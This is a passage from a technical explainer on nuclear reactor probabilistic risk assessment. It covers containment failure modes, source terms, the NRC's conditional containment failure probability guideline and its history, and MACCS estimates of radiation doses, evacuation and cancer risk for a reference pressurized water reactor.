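| Late burn | 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.15 | 14.3% | 0.29 |
| Slow overpressure | 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.5 | 40.4% | 0.81 |
| Containment holds | 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.5 | 40.4% | 0.81 |

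The top three rows add up to 5 percent and the next two to 55 percent, matching the chances of early and late failure given for this state in the earlier example. Doubling the chance of a tube rupture would raise the chance of early failure to nearly 8 percent and hardly change the others.

### What a branch probability means

Whether a spray pump starts is a matter of chance, since similar pumps sometimes start and sometimes don't. By contrast, the exact conditions presumably determine whether the hot leg or the thin steam generator tubes fail first, but analysts may not know which will. At high pressure, hot gas from the core weakens both. If the hot leg bursts first, the pressure falls and the release stays in the containment, but if the tubes fail first, the release bypasses it.

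A probability of 0.03 could therefore mean that conditions vary, for instance in how worn the tubes are, and that the tubes fail first in 3 percent of such accidents. The frequency of tube ruptures is then 0.06 per million reactor-years. It could also mean that analysts are 97 percent sure the tubes never fail first and 3 percent sure they always do, so the frequency is either zero or about 2 per million reactor-years. The average is the same in both cases, but under the second meaning any error applies to every reactor of that design.

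The NRC staff distinguish these meanings in principle. Their split fraction, or branch probability, represents variation between sequences and any simplifying assumptions. They express uncertainty about the fraction separately, through a distribution or an alternative calculation. The simplifications can matter a good deal. For example, the staff assumed that any detonation breaks the containment because they did not think a more detailed calculation was worth the effort.

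Differences between computer codes give some idea of how uncertain the physics is. An industry comparison ran MELCOR and MAAP, the code plant owners commonly use, on the accident at Fukushima Daiichi unit 1. In MAAP, collapsed fuel can block most of the steam flow through the core, while in MELCOR some steam always gets through. MELCOR therefore predicted two to three times as much hydrogen as MAAP, and hotter gas in the hot leg, which makes the hot leg more likely to burst. The developers had checked both codes against small experiments, but the codes diverge when extrapolated to a full-sized reactor. An analyst who switches codes may therefore change the probabilities on the hydrogen and tube branches together, without any new evidence about the plant.

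### How the containment fails at the reference plant

The table groups the 16 release categories by what happens to the containment. The frequencies, from the NRC overview, are per million reactor-critical-years and cover internal events and floods at power.

| Outcome | Circa-2012 | Share | 2020-FLEX | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment holds | 24.8 | 34% | 5.6 | 21% |
| Slow overpressure | 33.0 | 46% | 12.5 | 47% |
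| Burn or detonation hours after the vessel fails | 12.1 | 17% | 6.5 | 25% |
| Melt-through of the floor | 0.8 | 1.1% | 0.8 | 3.0% |
| Failure before or as the vessel fails | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.003 | 0.01% |
| Containment not sealed | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| Tubes rupture after core damage | 0.60 | 0.8% | 0.24 | 0.9% |
| Tubes rupture before core damage | 0.30 | 0.4% | 0.30 | 1.1% |
| Interfacing-system break | 0.34 | 0.5% | 0.34 | 1.3% |
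| Total | 72.0 | | 26.3 | |

Every core damage accident falls into one of these groups, so the totals should match the core damage frequencies of 64.7 and 26.7. The 2012 total is about 11 percent too high, so the shares are based on the release total.

**Slow overpressure.** Without sprays or coolers, decay heat keeps boiling water inside the containment and the melt releases more gas as it erodes the concrete, so the pressure rises for days. The NRC staff modeled the building's structure and found that its steel liner would probably start to tear at about 112 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. The tears would grow to between 0.3 and 1 square foot and let gas out fast enough to stop the pressure from rising. The building would break more violently, at about 160 pounds per square inch, only if the pressure rose faster than the tears could relieve it.

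**Hydrogen.** The cladding is mostly zirconium, which reacts with steam at high temperature:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂ + heat

The heat speeds up the reaction, and the hydrogen escapes into the containment. There it can burn and raise the pressure, or detonate and send out a shock wave. Hydrogen burned inside the containment at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the building survived. Later studies found scattered damage to materials but no obvious loss of the equipment needed to control the accident. At the reference plant, most of the risk from combustion comes hours after the vessel fails, when molten core material has reacted with the concrete and released more hydrogen and carbon monoxide. Whether anything ignites the gas is one of the most important uncertainties in the NRC results. The assumption that every detonation breaks the containment raises the combustion share.

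When the molten core reaches the concrete floor, the concrete breaks down and gives off steam and carbon dioxide. Hot metal in the melt converts some of this to hydrogen and carbon monoxide. If enough water reaches the melt, the melt may cool and stop advancing. Otherwise it can eventually go through the floor. In the simulation chosen to represent this outcome, melting through took 129 hours, and less than 1 percent of even the noble gases, such as xenon, reached the air. The staff passed only airborne releases on to Level 3, so the results exclude any harm from contaminated groundwater.

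A steam explosion can occur when molten fuel drops into water, breaks into fine droplets and boils the water almost instantly. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimated that each core melt had about a 1 in 100 chance of causing an explosion inside the reactor vessel that would throw the vessel's upper head through the containment. The NRC staff now consider a steam explosion strong enough to break the containment very unlikely.

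Direct containment heating can occur if the vessel fails at high pressure and sprays molten fuel into the containment as fine droplets. The droplets heat the air rapidly and may set off a hydrogen burn. The staff found vessel failure at very high pressure exceedingly unlikely, because the hot leg usually bursts first. All the violent threats before or during vessel failure, including early hydrogen burns, now add up to about 1 in 10,000 core damage accidents.

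When containment fails to seal, the main causes are unnoticed tears and maintenance errors. The valves that should close the pipes running through the containment wall can also fail to close, but this matters less. Large openings are rarer than small ones, partly because staff are more likely to discover them while the plant is running.

An **interfacing-system break** can occur where low-pressure piping outside the containment connects to the reactor through closed valves. If the valves fail, reactor water at full pressure can burst the piping, and the release goes straight into the neighboring auxiliary building. The building's filters kept in nearly all the iodine and cesium from a two-inch break, but an eight-inch break overwhelmed them.

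**Steam generator tubes** separate the reactor water from the steam lines that leave the containment. A tube may rupture as the initiating event, or hot gas may break it after core damage.

All the large early releases in the study come from tube ruptures after core damage and from interfacing-system breaks. In the Circa-2012 case, their combined frequency is 0.93 per million reactor-critical-years, and tube ruptures account for 64 percent of it. FLEX and the new seals lower this frequency to 0.57 per million, but they don't reduce releases from interfacing-system breaks, which then make up 58 percent of the total. Because core damage frequency falls by a larger proportion, the share of core damage accidents with a large early release rises from 1.3 to 2.2 percent. The share with late containment failure rises from 64 to 75 percent.

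The share of accidents in which the containment holds fell partly because the staff changed how they count some very slow blackouts. In the 2012 model, they counted these blackouts as ending with an intact containment if crews kept the steam-driven pump going by hand. In the simulation of this case, the melt broke through the vessel only at hour 152, and the simulation stopped at hour 168. In the updated model, the staff instead credit this action at Level 1, as a way of preventing core damage.

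### Source terms

The NRC staff took the source term for each release category from one simulation. The table gives the percentage of the core's noble gases, iodine and cesium that reached the environment in nine of these simulations. Zero hours means the path out was open from the beginning.

| Outcome | Containment opens (hours) | Noble gases | Iodine | Cesium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment holds | – | 1 | <1 | <1 |
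| Melt-through of the floor | 129 | <1 | <1 | <1 |
| Slow overpressure, no scrubbing | 48 | 91 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Late burn, no scrubbing | 28 | 99 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Containment not sealed | 0 | 98 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Failure as the vessel fails | 22 | 99 | 15 | 16 |
| Tubes rupture after core damage | 10 | 95 | 23 | 9.2 |
| Eight-inch interfacing-system break, no scrubbing | 0 | 86 | 14 | 13 |
| Tubes rupture first, relief valve stuck open | 0 | 92 | 34 | 25 |

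Noble gases do not settle or dissolve, so nearly all of them escape once there is a hole in the containment. Iodine and cesium mostly travel as particles. If the containment holds for two days, these particles have time to settle on surfaces, and about 99 percent of the cesium stays inside. Some of the iodine later evaporates from the surfaces, and this accounts for most of the iodine released when containment fails late.

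The largest release in the table does not count as a large early release, because the staff estimated that officials would have about four hours' warning. Containment failure at the same time as vessel failure doesn't count either, because the representative accident develops slowly enough to give 14 hours' warning.

A single run may represent its category poorly. When the staff simulated a different accident, with working fan coolers, and forced the containment to fail when the vessel did, less than 1 percent of the cesium escaped instead of 16 percent. Much of the difference came from particles settling in a gallery under the containment wall, and the staff consider settling in such outer spaces more speculative than settling inside the containment.

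The category frequencies are also uncertain. In the NRC's sampling for the 2020-FLEX case, the 95th percentile was 13 times the 5th for unscrubbed slow overpressure, 134 times for containment failure before or as the vessel fails, and about 800 times for melt-through of the floor. For all large early releases together, the ratio was 18, about twice the ratio for core damage frequency. As at Level 1, these ranges exclude uncertainty from modeling choices, which here include the choice of code and representative run.

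### How experts set the branches in 1990, and what experiments settled

NUREG-1150 addressed the same questions with far fewer experiments to draw on. For the most important issues that no calculation could resolve, it used expert elicitation, a formal way of turning specialists' judgments into probabilities. Reviewers had criticized how the first draft, NRC (1987), used expert opinion, so the NRC team redid much of the work. The team recruited panels from national laboratories, universities and industry, and trained the members to express their beliefs as probability distributions. The experts heard presentations on each issue and studied it on their own before an interviewer elicited their judgments. The team then averaged the distributions, giving each expert equal weight, and sampled from the result.

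Averaging experts' probability estimates can hide disagreement among them. At Peach Bottom, a boiling water reactor in Pennsylvania, experts disagreed about whether molten fuel would flow across the containment floor and melt through the steel wall once the reactor vessel had failed. Some thought this nearly certain and others nearly impossible, so the average fell in a middle range that few of them believed. Further research in the early 1990s found that both groups could be right, because melt-through was very unlikely if water covered the floor and likely if the floor was dry. The question then became whether crews could get water to the floor, which analysts can assess much as they assess any other safety function.

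Research in the 1990s also settled much of the argument about violent early containment failure. A second NRC expert group concluded that steam explosions inside the vessel were no longer a significant source of risk. Scaled-down tests at Sandia and Argonne national laboratories showed that structures around and below the vessel catch much of the ejected fuel, and the NRC treated direct containment heating as resolved for pressurized water reactors with large dry containments like the reference plant's. These conclusions do not automatically apply to US reactors with smaller containments that rely on ice or pools of water to condense steam.

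Researchers have not settled whether the tubes or the hot leg would fail first in every case, or how reliably water can stop a deep pool of melt from eroding concrete. Analysts still use expert judgment, and the NRC says the Level 3 project tried out new ways to elicit it.

### What Fukushima confirmed and corrected

In March 2011, three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down after a long loss of power. The accident bore out the basic Level 2 picture, as the cores overheated within hours to days, produced large amounts of hydrogen and put their containments under more pressure than they could hold. It also showed that hydrogen could cause its worst damage outside the containments. Nitrogen kept the hydrogen from burning inside them, but the hydrogen leaked into the surrounding buildings and exploded. Unit 4's reactor had no fuel in it at the time, but its building exploded because hydrogen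 had come from unit 3 through shared ventilation pipes.

The Level 3 project only partly reflects that lesson. The NRC staff included the neighboring auxiliary building in their MELCOR model, but in too little detail to predict where gas would collect. They acknowledge that this may understate the chance of an explosion there. They also used judgment to set the pressure at which the building fails, about 10% above atmospheric pressure.

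Fukushima's operators also had to work with misleading instruments. Unit 1's water-level gauge gave false readings because water in its reference pipe had boiled away. In unit 2, a pressure reading fell at about the time of the unit 4 explosion, and people took the drop as a sign that the containment had failed. Investigators now think the sensor had broken. Crews faced high radiation and conflicting information, and chose to bring in fire engines instead of repairing the installed pumps.

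Analysts have no established method for estimating human error in such conditions. The NRC staff generally assigned failure probabilities between 0.1 and 1 to the actions they considered after core damage, and they gave no credit for new actions during a blackout. The benefit of successful actions varies widely. In one simulated loss of cooling water, crews used a condensate pump to feed two steam generators before the vessel failed, which prevented containment failure and cut the release about a hundredfold. In the same accident, spraying the containment with fire water after the vessel failed delayed containment failure from hour 90 to hour 120 but changed little else.

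Late containment failure is therefore probably less likely than the tables suggest, though by how much is a guess. As a test, the NRC staff assumed that crews could control the containment pressure nine times out of ten, and the frequency of large releases fell to about a third of its original value. The frequency of large early releases did not change, because those accidents would be over too soon for such actions to help.

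## How much of the protection should rest on containment?

In the updated model of the reference plant, 78.5 percent of core damage accidents end in containment failure or bypass. The NRC's guideline for new reactor designs is about 10 percent. The reference plant is older and doesn't have to meet it, but the gap raises the question of whether regulators who use PRA should care why large releases are rare, as long as they are rare enough. They can be rare because cores seldom melt or because containments hold.

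The guideline applies to the conditional containment failure probability (CCFP), the probability of containment failure or bypass given core damage. The NRC staff calculate it as

CCFP = frequency of releases through a failed or bypassed containment / frequency of all releases

The denominator includes the slight leakage from an intact containment. Every core damage accident produces at least that leakage, so the denominator should equal the core damage frequency.

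### The argument for a separate limit

Suppose a regulator limits only large releases, to 1 per million reactor-years. Plant A meets the limit by prevention alone, with 1 core damage accident per million reactor-years and a containment that never holds. Plant B also meets it, with 10 core damage accidents per million reactor-years and a containment that holds nine times out of ten. The table shows how many large releases each plant would have per million reactor-years if the analysts had made various mistakes. In the last two rows, the analysts missed a type of accident that damages the core 10 times per million reactor-years.

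| Mistake in the core damage estimate | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Every frequency is ten times too low | 10 | 10 |
| Missed accident, containment unaffected | 11 | 2 |
| Missed accident that also disables containment | 11 | 11 |

Plant B does better in only one of these cases. A working containment is a hedge against accidents that nobody thought of, provided they leave it working. At the reference plant, whatever makes the core overheat usually also disables the sprays and fan coolers. The building's strength is a better hedge because it doesn't depend on electric power.

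### How the NRC arrived at one in ten

General Electric accepted the figure in 1987 for its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR). An NRC letter to the company, *Advanced Boiling Water Reactor Containment Performance Criteria*, gives the goal as a CCFP below one in ten "when weighted over credible core damage sequences". The NRC staff were inconsistent about applying the idea more widely. They advised the commissioners, who set the agency's policy, against a separate containment criterion, then proposed one in a draft review of the industry's requirements for new plants. The two positions were "directly at odds", according to NRC correspondence from 1989.

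The staff gave their reasons in a January 1990 policy paper, SECY-90-016, *Evolutionary Light Water Reactor (LWR) Certification Issues* (Taylor, 1990). Taylor appealed to defense in depth, the practice of placing several barriers between the fuel and the public, which he described as "not putting all the eggs in one basket". He wrote that PRA results near one in a million per year are very uncertain because data on common-cause failures are limited, human error is hard to quantify, the list of accidents may be incomplete and the physics is uncertain.

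Taylor, the NRC's executive director for operations, recommended that designers meet either a CCFP of 0.1 or a deterministic test, meaning one without probabilities. In the test, stresses in the containment must stay within an engineering code limit for at least 24 hours after core damage begins. After that, the containment must still prevent uncontrolled releases. The 24 hours give radioactive material in the containment air time to decay, so operators could then vent the building without exceeding the NRC's dose guidelines.

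*The Containment Performance Goal, External Events Sequences* (Taylor, 1992) confirmed that a containment has failed under the 0.1 guideline when the leakage is uncontrollable and well above the design value. Deliberate venting doesn't count as failure, so a vent can determine whether a design meets the guideline. General Electric calculated a CCFP of about 0.5 for the ABWR without a vent and about 0.06 with one, although the NRC staff expected the design to meet the agency's health goals by a wide margin either way.

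Combustion Engineering, another manufacturer, expected its System 80+ design to meet the guideline if the calculation included only accident sequences more frequent than 1 per million reactor-years. The calculation would also leave out external events that break the core and the containment together, if they were rarer than 1 per 100,000 reactor-years. The containment offers no protection in those events, so leaving them out makes the ratio look better.

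The Electric Power Research Institute, which was writing the industry's requirements, opposed explicit criteria of this kind. Its utility members thought the criteria could unbalance a design and discourage new ways of protecting the core. The Commission partly agreed. Chilk (1990), in *SECY-90-16*, reported that the commissioners had approved 0.1 as a basis for guidance but told the staff not to impose it as a requirement or let it discourage prevention.

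The commissioners also ended up with inconsistent numbers. For new designs, the staff had proposed a limit of 1 core damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years. The Commission kept its goal of 1 in 10,000, but approved a goal of 1 in a million for large releases. A design that barely met the core damage goal and the 0.1 guideline would have a containment failure once in 100,000 reactor-years. If every failure meant a large release, that would be ten times the rate allowed by the large release goal. Under the same assumption, the staff's proposed limit would have been consistent with the other two numbers.

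By April 1993 the staff had doubts too. In SECY-93-087, *Policy, Technical, and Licensing Issues Pertaining to Evolutionary and Advanced Light-Water Reactor*, Taylor (1993) conceded that as designers make core damage rarer, it becomes less clear how a containment would cope with the even rarer accidents that remain. For passive designs, which rely more on gravity and natural circulation than on pumps, he recommended the 24-hour test, and only for "the more likely severe accident challenges". The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had argued that the agency should use CCFP to develop its own requirements, not merely pass the ratio on to applicants.

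Applicants who follow NRC's *RG 1.206* still compare their designs with both the 24-hour goal and a CCFP of about 0.1, which is now calculated across all the core damage sequences in the PRA.

### Why the ratio rose at a plant that became safer

FLEX and the new pump seals cut the frequency of large releases at the reference plant from 44 to 17 per million reactor-critical-years, but the plant's CCFP got worse. The table gives rounded frequencies per million reactor-critical-years for internal events and floods at power.

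| | Circa-2012 | 2020-FLEX | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment holds | 24.8 | 5.6 | 19.2 |
| Containment fails or is bypassed | 47.2 | 20.6 | 26.6 |
| All releases | 72.0 | 26.3 | 45.8 |
| Share with failure or bypass | 65.6% | 78.5% | 58% |

The containment would have failed in 58 percent of the prevented accidents, compared with an average of 65.6 percent across all the plant's core damage accidents before the change. Preventing them therefore raised the average for the rest. CCFP rises whenever a change prevents accidents that are less likely than average to involve containment failure.

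A plant can also come to meet the guideline by having more core melts. Suppose the updated plant had 180 more per million years and its containment withstood every one. Its CCFP would fall to 10 percent, which meets the guideline, even though containment would fail as often as before and the core damage frequency would be about 2 in 10,000 per year. Only a separate limit on core damage would rule this out.

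Some of the rise at the reference plant comes from a change in classification, because the updated model no longer counts some very slow blackouts as accidents in which the containment holds. The first CCFP is also too low, because the 2012 release total exceeds the core damage frequency by 11 percent. The next table shows how much the CCFP depends on the choice of numerator and denominator.

| Ratio | Circa-2012 | 2020-FLEX |
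|---|---|---|
| Failures and bypasses / all releases (the NRC's CCFP) | 65.6% | 78.5% |
| Failures and bypasses / core damage frequency | 73.0% | 77.2% |
| Large releases / core damage frequency | 67.3% | 65.5% |

The second row probably overcorrects, because the excess in the 2012 total also inflates the failures. If so, the real rise is between 4 and 13 percentage points. The third row shows no rise. Large releases exclude melt-through of the floor and late burns that occur after sprays have cleaned the air, and FLEX did little to reduce either.

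### How long should analysts follow the accident?

The NRC staff modeled most accidents for seven days and gave no credit for longer-term actions, such as venting the containment or using FLEX to restore power after core damage. Under these assumptions, the containment fails late in about 64 percent of core damage accidents in the Circa-2012 model. When the staff ended the modeling after about two days, the share fell below 20 percent.

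Two earlier cutoffs were tried for the updated model, both counted from when operators switch to their severe accident guidelines, which is roughly when core damage begins. Frequencies are per million reactor-critical-years.

| Releases end | CCFP | Large releases | Large early releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 hours after the switch | 28.1% | 5.0 | 0.57 |
| 60 hours after the switch | 67.7% | 5.0 | 0.57 |
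| 7 days after the accident starts | 78.5% | 17.5 | 0.57 |

The jump between the first two rows comes from a single simulation, which represents slow overpressure without sprays. This category makes up 40 percent of the release frequency. The containment fails at hour 48 in the simulation, so the 36-hour cutoff excludes the whole category and the 60-hour cutoff includes all of it. In real accidents of this type, the containment would fail at different times. The frequency of large releases doesn't increase until a later cutoff, because the simulated release isn't big enough to count as large until about hour 68.

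Stopping the analysis at two days in effect assumes that crews prevent the failure of every containment still intact by then, while running it to seven days assumes that a week of effort, with outside help, achieves nothing. Neither figure is therefore a forecast. The seven-day figure fairly describes a plant left to itself, but it probably overstates how often containments would fail.

Estimating how likely late actions are to work would be better, but the staff considered that generally beyond the state of practice. Besides pressure control, they tested the effect of burning off gas before it builds up and of flooding the floor under the reactor vessel, assuming a failure probability of 0.1 for each action.

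| Late actions credited | Large releases per million | CCFP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 78.5% |
| Pressure control | 6.3 | 78.5% |
| Pressure control and flooding the floor | 6.3 | 37.4% |
| All three | 3.1 | 19.4% |

Pressure control alone makes large releases much rarer but does not change CCFP, because the staff assumed that if the containment did not fail from overpressure, the melt would eventually go through the floor. That counts as a failure even though very little reaches the air. The staff also ignored how actions can interfere with each other. For instance, controlling the pressure may change how likely the gas is to burn.

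The choice of time limit can also make the two US tests give different results. In the slow overpressure simulation, the containment fails about 44 hours after core damage begins. The reference plant would therefore seem to pass the 24-hour test in its most common failure mode, while missing the 0.1 guideline by a wide margin. In the simulation of a late burn, the containment fails after only about 12 hours, so whether the plant passes the 24-hour test depends on whether a burn is one of the "more likely" challenges. The two tests don't seem to offer comparable protection at a plant like this one.

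### Balance or total risk

The objection to any separate containment limit is that it constrains a ratio, when the harm to people comes from releases. The NRC staff made this argument about their own result, writing that the most relevant fact was the large fall in the frequency of accidents that lead to containment failure. A designer judged on CCFP might pay for a vent when a more reliable diesel generator would prevent more releases for the same money. Preventing core damage also saves the plant and spares its workers a dangerous recovery.

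Defenders of a separate limit can reply that total risk is a calculated number, and that a second barrier is meant for the accidents the calculation misses. How much protection the barrier adds in those accidents depends on how often an unforeseen cause of core damage leaves the containment working. Past accidents provide little evidence on this. At Three Mile Island, operators misread the state of the reactor, but the containment held. At Fukushima, the flood that disabled core cooling also disabled most of the means of protecting the containments.

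Even if the hedge is worth having, CCFP is an awkward way to require it, because its value changes whenever core damage frequency does. Engineers can check whether a containment passes the 24-hour test without knowing the core damage frequency. But the test covers only the more likely challenges to the building, and a ruptured steam generator tube can let radioactive material bypass a building that is intact.

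The Commission has avoided giving much formal weight to either prevention or mitigation. In *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2000) proposed making the prevention of severe core damage a qualitative safety goal, partly to show that prevention and mitigation need to be balanced. Vietti-Cook (2000) reported in *Staff Requirements* that the commissioners rejected the proposal.

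### Practical elimination

Many other countries start from the release and work backward. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements call for the "practical elimination" of conditions that could lead to an early or large release. A condition counts as practically eliminated if it is physically impossible, or if the designer can show with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association adopted a similar objective for new reactors in 2010. It added that, in the remaining core melt accidents, the public should need protection only in a limited area and for a limited time, and no one should have to relocate permanently.

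Designers are not supposed to rely only on a calculated probability below some cutoff, so they address each threat to containment separately. In the EPR, a French-German pressurized water reactor, dedicated valves lower the reactor pressure before the vessel can fail, catalytic devices remove hydrogen, and the melt flows into a spreading area where water cools it. Preventing slow overpressure, the main problem at the reference plant, requires reliable heat removal or a filtered vent. Several European countries, including Sweden, Germany and France, fitted filtered vents to existing plants in the 1980s and 1990s.

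An improvement like FLEX can't make a plant look worse under this approach, because the list of conditions to eliminate doesn't depend on how often the core melts. But deciding that a condition is "extremely unlikely" with "high confidence" still takes judgment, which is difficult for something like tube rupture because nobody can test it at full scale.

Finland combines the approaches. Its limits for new plants are 1 core damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years and 1 large release per 2 million, so a plant at both limits would have a ratio of large releases to core damage accidents of 0.05. Its regulator also requires that early containment failures make up only a small part of the core damage frequency.

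A separate test of containment matters most for plants with a very low calculated core damage frequency, such as the AP1000, a passive design from Westinghouse. For internal events at power, Westinghouse calculated about 0.24 core damage accidents and 0.02 large releases per million reactor-years, a ratio of about 8 percent. On those figures, the plant would meet the US large release goal with no containment. Operating experience can't confirm a core damage frequency of one in 4 million reactor-years, so a regulator who relied on the release goal alone would be trusting the Level 1 model completely.

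## How is the harm from a release estimated?

The NRC staff use MACCS (the MELCOR Accident Consequence Code System) to estimate the deaths, cancers and costs that follow a release. Sandia National Laboratories develops the program for the agency. *NRC’s Level 3 PRA (Offsite Consequence Analysis) Status* (Compton, 2014) explains that the staff organized their written account of the Level 3 project's consequence analysis around the program's inputs.

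### Weather and the plume

Analysts divide the land around the plant into rings and compass sectors, and enter the population and land use of each cell. They also enter a year of hourly records of wind, rain and atmospheric stability. An accident could start in any of those 8,760 hours. Analysts usually sort the hours into groups with similar weather and draw a sample from each, often about a thousand starting times in all. Grouping ensures that rare but harmful conditions, such as rain over a town, appear in the sample.

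In each weather trial, MACCS splits the release into segments, typically an hour long. Each segment travels in a straight line in the direction the wind was blowing when it left the plant. Wind speed, stability and rain can change along the way, but the direction can't. The standard model for how a segment spreads is the Gaussian plume:

χ(x, y, z) = Q′ / (2π u σy σz) × exp(−y² / 2σy²) × [exp(−(z − H)² / 2σz²) + exp(−(z + H)² / 2σz²)]

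Here χ is the concentration in the air, in becquerels per cubic meter, at a point x meters downwind, y meters to the side of the plume's centerline and z meters above the ground. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. Q′ is the release rate in becquerels per second, u is the wind speed in meters per second, and H is the height of the centerline. The plume's sideways and vertical spreads, σy and σz, are in meters and grow with x. The second term in the square brackets accounts for material that reaches the ground and bounces back into the air.

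Atmospheric stability determines how fast the plume spreads. Turbulence dilutes the plume quickly on a sunny afternoon, but on a clear, calm night the plume stays narrow and concentrated. A hot release also rises, so it may pass over the nearest houses.

### A worked dose

A reactor of the reference plant's size holds roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ becquerels of cesium-137. In the simulation of slow overpressure, about 1 percent of the cesium escapes, or 4 × 10¹⁵ becquerels. Suppose it all leaves at ground level in a steady wind of 5 meters per second under an overcast sky. At 10 kilometers, a common set of curves gives spreads of 566 and 150 meters. For a person on the centerline at ground level, the formula reduces to Q / (π u σy σz). Using the total release Q instead of the rate gives the concentration added up over the whole passage of the plume:

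4 × 10¹⁵ / (π × 5 × 566 × 150) = 3.0 × 10⁹ becquerel-seconds per cubic meter

An adult breathes about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ cubic meters of air per second and so inhales a million becquerels. At about 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ sieverts per becquerel, the dose is 0.0046 sieverts, or about 0.5 rem. US regulators usually use the rem, which is a hundredth of a sievert.

Some of the cesium also settles on the ground. Analysts multiply the summed concentration by a deposition velocity, here 0.003 meters per second, to get 9 million becquerels per square meter. A person who stood outdoors there for a year would receive about 17 rem. Buildings block much of the radiation, so a resident with a normal routine might receive 5 rem, ten times the dose from inhalation.

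This example overstates the dose from a real slow release, which would last for days while the wind changed direction. But it also leaves out iodine, cesium-134 and everything else in the plume. Rain could make the dose much higher. If rain washed out one ten-thousandth of the airborne cesium every second as the plume passed over, it would leave about six times as much on the ground as dry settling.

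The deposition velocity is uncertain because it depends on particle size, wind and the surface below. In an uncertainty analysis for a boiling water reactor, the NRC found that the inputs that mattered most for cancer risk were the deposition velocity, the failure probability of a relief valve and a factor in the cancer model.

MACCS adds up doses from several pathways. While the plume passes, people receive radiation directly from the cloud and from what they inhale. Afterward they receive it from the ground and from dust that the wind stirs up. They may also eat or drink contaminated food and water.

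### Moving people and cleaning land

Analysts model the emergency response because people are not expected to stay on contaminated ground for a year. They divide the population into groups that behave differently, such as schoolchildren, hospital patients and people who leave without being told to. Each group has its own delay before leaving and its own travel speed. Past NRC studies have assumed that about 0.5 percent of people refuse to evacuate. People who shelter indoors get a lower dose from the cloud and the ground. Those outside the evacuation zone move later if their projected dose is high enough.

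The emergency phase usually covers about the first week. After that, the results depend on when people may live on the land again. The NRC staff used the Environmental Protection Agency's guideline of 2 rem in the first year and 0.5 rem in any later year. They note that nobody knows what cleanup standard officials would choose after a severe accident.

In the worked example, the projected 5 rem exceeds the first-year guideline, so residents have to leave. They can return once the yearly dose has fallen tenfold. Radioactive decay alone would take about a century to do that, although some of the cesium would sink into the soil before then. Earlier NRC studies allowed for a light cleanup that cuts doses threefold and a heavy one that cuts them fifteenfold, so this land would need the heavy one. If cleanup would cost more than the property is worth, the model counts the property as a total loss.

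Farmland has separate criteria, based on how much radioactive material crops and milk would contain. The total cost includes lodging for displaced people, lost use of property, cleanup, destroyed food and condemned land.

### Early deaths and later cancers

A very high dose over a short time destroys bone marrow and other tissue, and can kill within weeks or months. MACCS calculates the risk with a curve of the form

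risk = 1 − exp[−ln 2 × (D / D₅₀)^β]

where D is the dose to the organ, D₅₀ is the dose that kills half of those exposed, and β sets how steep the curve is. Below a threshold the risk is zero. With illustrative values of 500 rem for D₅₀, 6 for β and 200 rem for the threshold, a dose of 500 rem kills half the people exposed, 250 rem kills about 1 percent and 190 rem kills no one. Halving the dose can therefore prevent nearly all of the deaths, and a few hours' head start may be enough.

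For cancers, the NRC uses the linear no-threshold model, in which the added risk is proportional to the dose, however small. A common round figure is 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 people who each receive 1 rem. Someone who returns home and receives 0.5 rem in a year would have an added risk of fatal cancer of 1 in 4,000. Tiny doses also add up across a large population. If a million people each receive 0.002 rem, less than 1 percent of what natural sources give most people in a year, the calculation yields one death.

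### The reference plant's early deaths

For internal events and floods at power in the Circa-2012 case, the NRC calculated an average individual early fatality risk of 3.4 × 10⁻¹³ per reactor-critical-year for people living within a mile of the site boundary. The staff estimated that accidents causing more than one early death within 50 miles would occur less than once in 100 billion years, with large uncertainty.

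Four release categories account for almost all of the early fatality risk. In the table, warning time runs from the declaration of a general emergency until 1 percent of the core's iodine has escaped. The last column is the risk divided by the frequency, which gives the average person's chance of early death if that release happens.

| Release | Warning (hours) | Frequency per million reactor-critical-years | Share of early risk | Chance of death per million people |
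|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfacing-system break, no scrubbing | 2 | 0.10 | 62% | 2.1 |
| Interfacing-system break, scrubbed | 2 | 0.23 | 27% | 0.4 |
| Tubes rupture after core damage | 3 | 0.60 | 10% | 0.06 |
| Tubes rupture first, relief valve open | 4 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.25 |

Even in the worst of these, the average chance of an early death is about 2 in a million, because nearly everyone in the model evacuates in time. The releases that cause most of the cancer risk allow even more time to evacuate, at least 30 hours.

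Tube ruptures after core damage are the most frequent of the four but contribute only a tenth of the early fatality risk, while a break in one of two suction lines of the residual heat removal system, which cools the reactor after shutdown, contributes 58 percent. FLEX and the new pump seals don't prevent such breaks, so they lower the early fatality risk by only 6 percent, to 3.2 × 10⁻¹³, even though they cut core damage frequency by 59 percent.

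A figure of once in 100 billion years is evidence that the accidents in the model rarely kill anyone quickly. It is hard to believe as a forecast, since that is several times the age of the universe. The real frequency of early deaths probably depends more on what the model leaves out, such as sabotage or an evacuation that goes badly wrong.

### The reference plant's cancers

The average risk of a fatal cancer for people within 10 miles is 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-critical-year in the Circa-2012 case and 9.6 × 10⁻⁹ with FLEX. This risk and the early fatality risk are both well below the NRC's health objectives. The accidents that create the cancer risk are quite different from those that cause early deaths. Station blackouts contribute about 80 percent of the cancer risk in the Circa-2012 case, which is why FLEX reduces it so much.

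The next table divides the cancer risk by frequency in the same way, for four of the Circa-2012 release categories.

| Release | Cesium released | Share of cancer risk | Chance of fatal cancer per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow overpressure, no scrubbing | 1.0% | 69% | 6.1 |
| Late burn, no scrubbing | 3.2% | 23% | 6.6 |
| Tubes rupture after core damage | 9.2% | 2% | 8.3 |
| Containment holds | <1% | 1% | 0.15 |

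A release with nine times as much cesium raises the average cancer risk by only about a third, probably because people stay away longer or crews clean more until the dose meets the same guideline. Most of the calculated cancers come from small doses over many years after people return home, so the return guideline largely determines how high the individual risk can go. The extra contamination instead displaces more people and raises costs.

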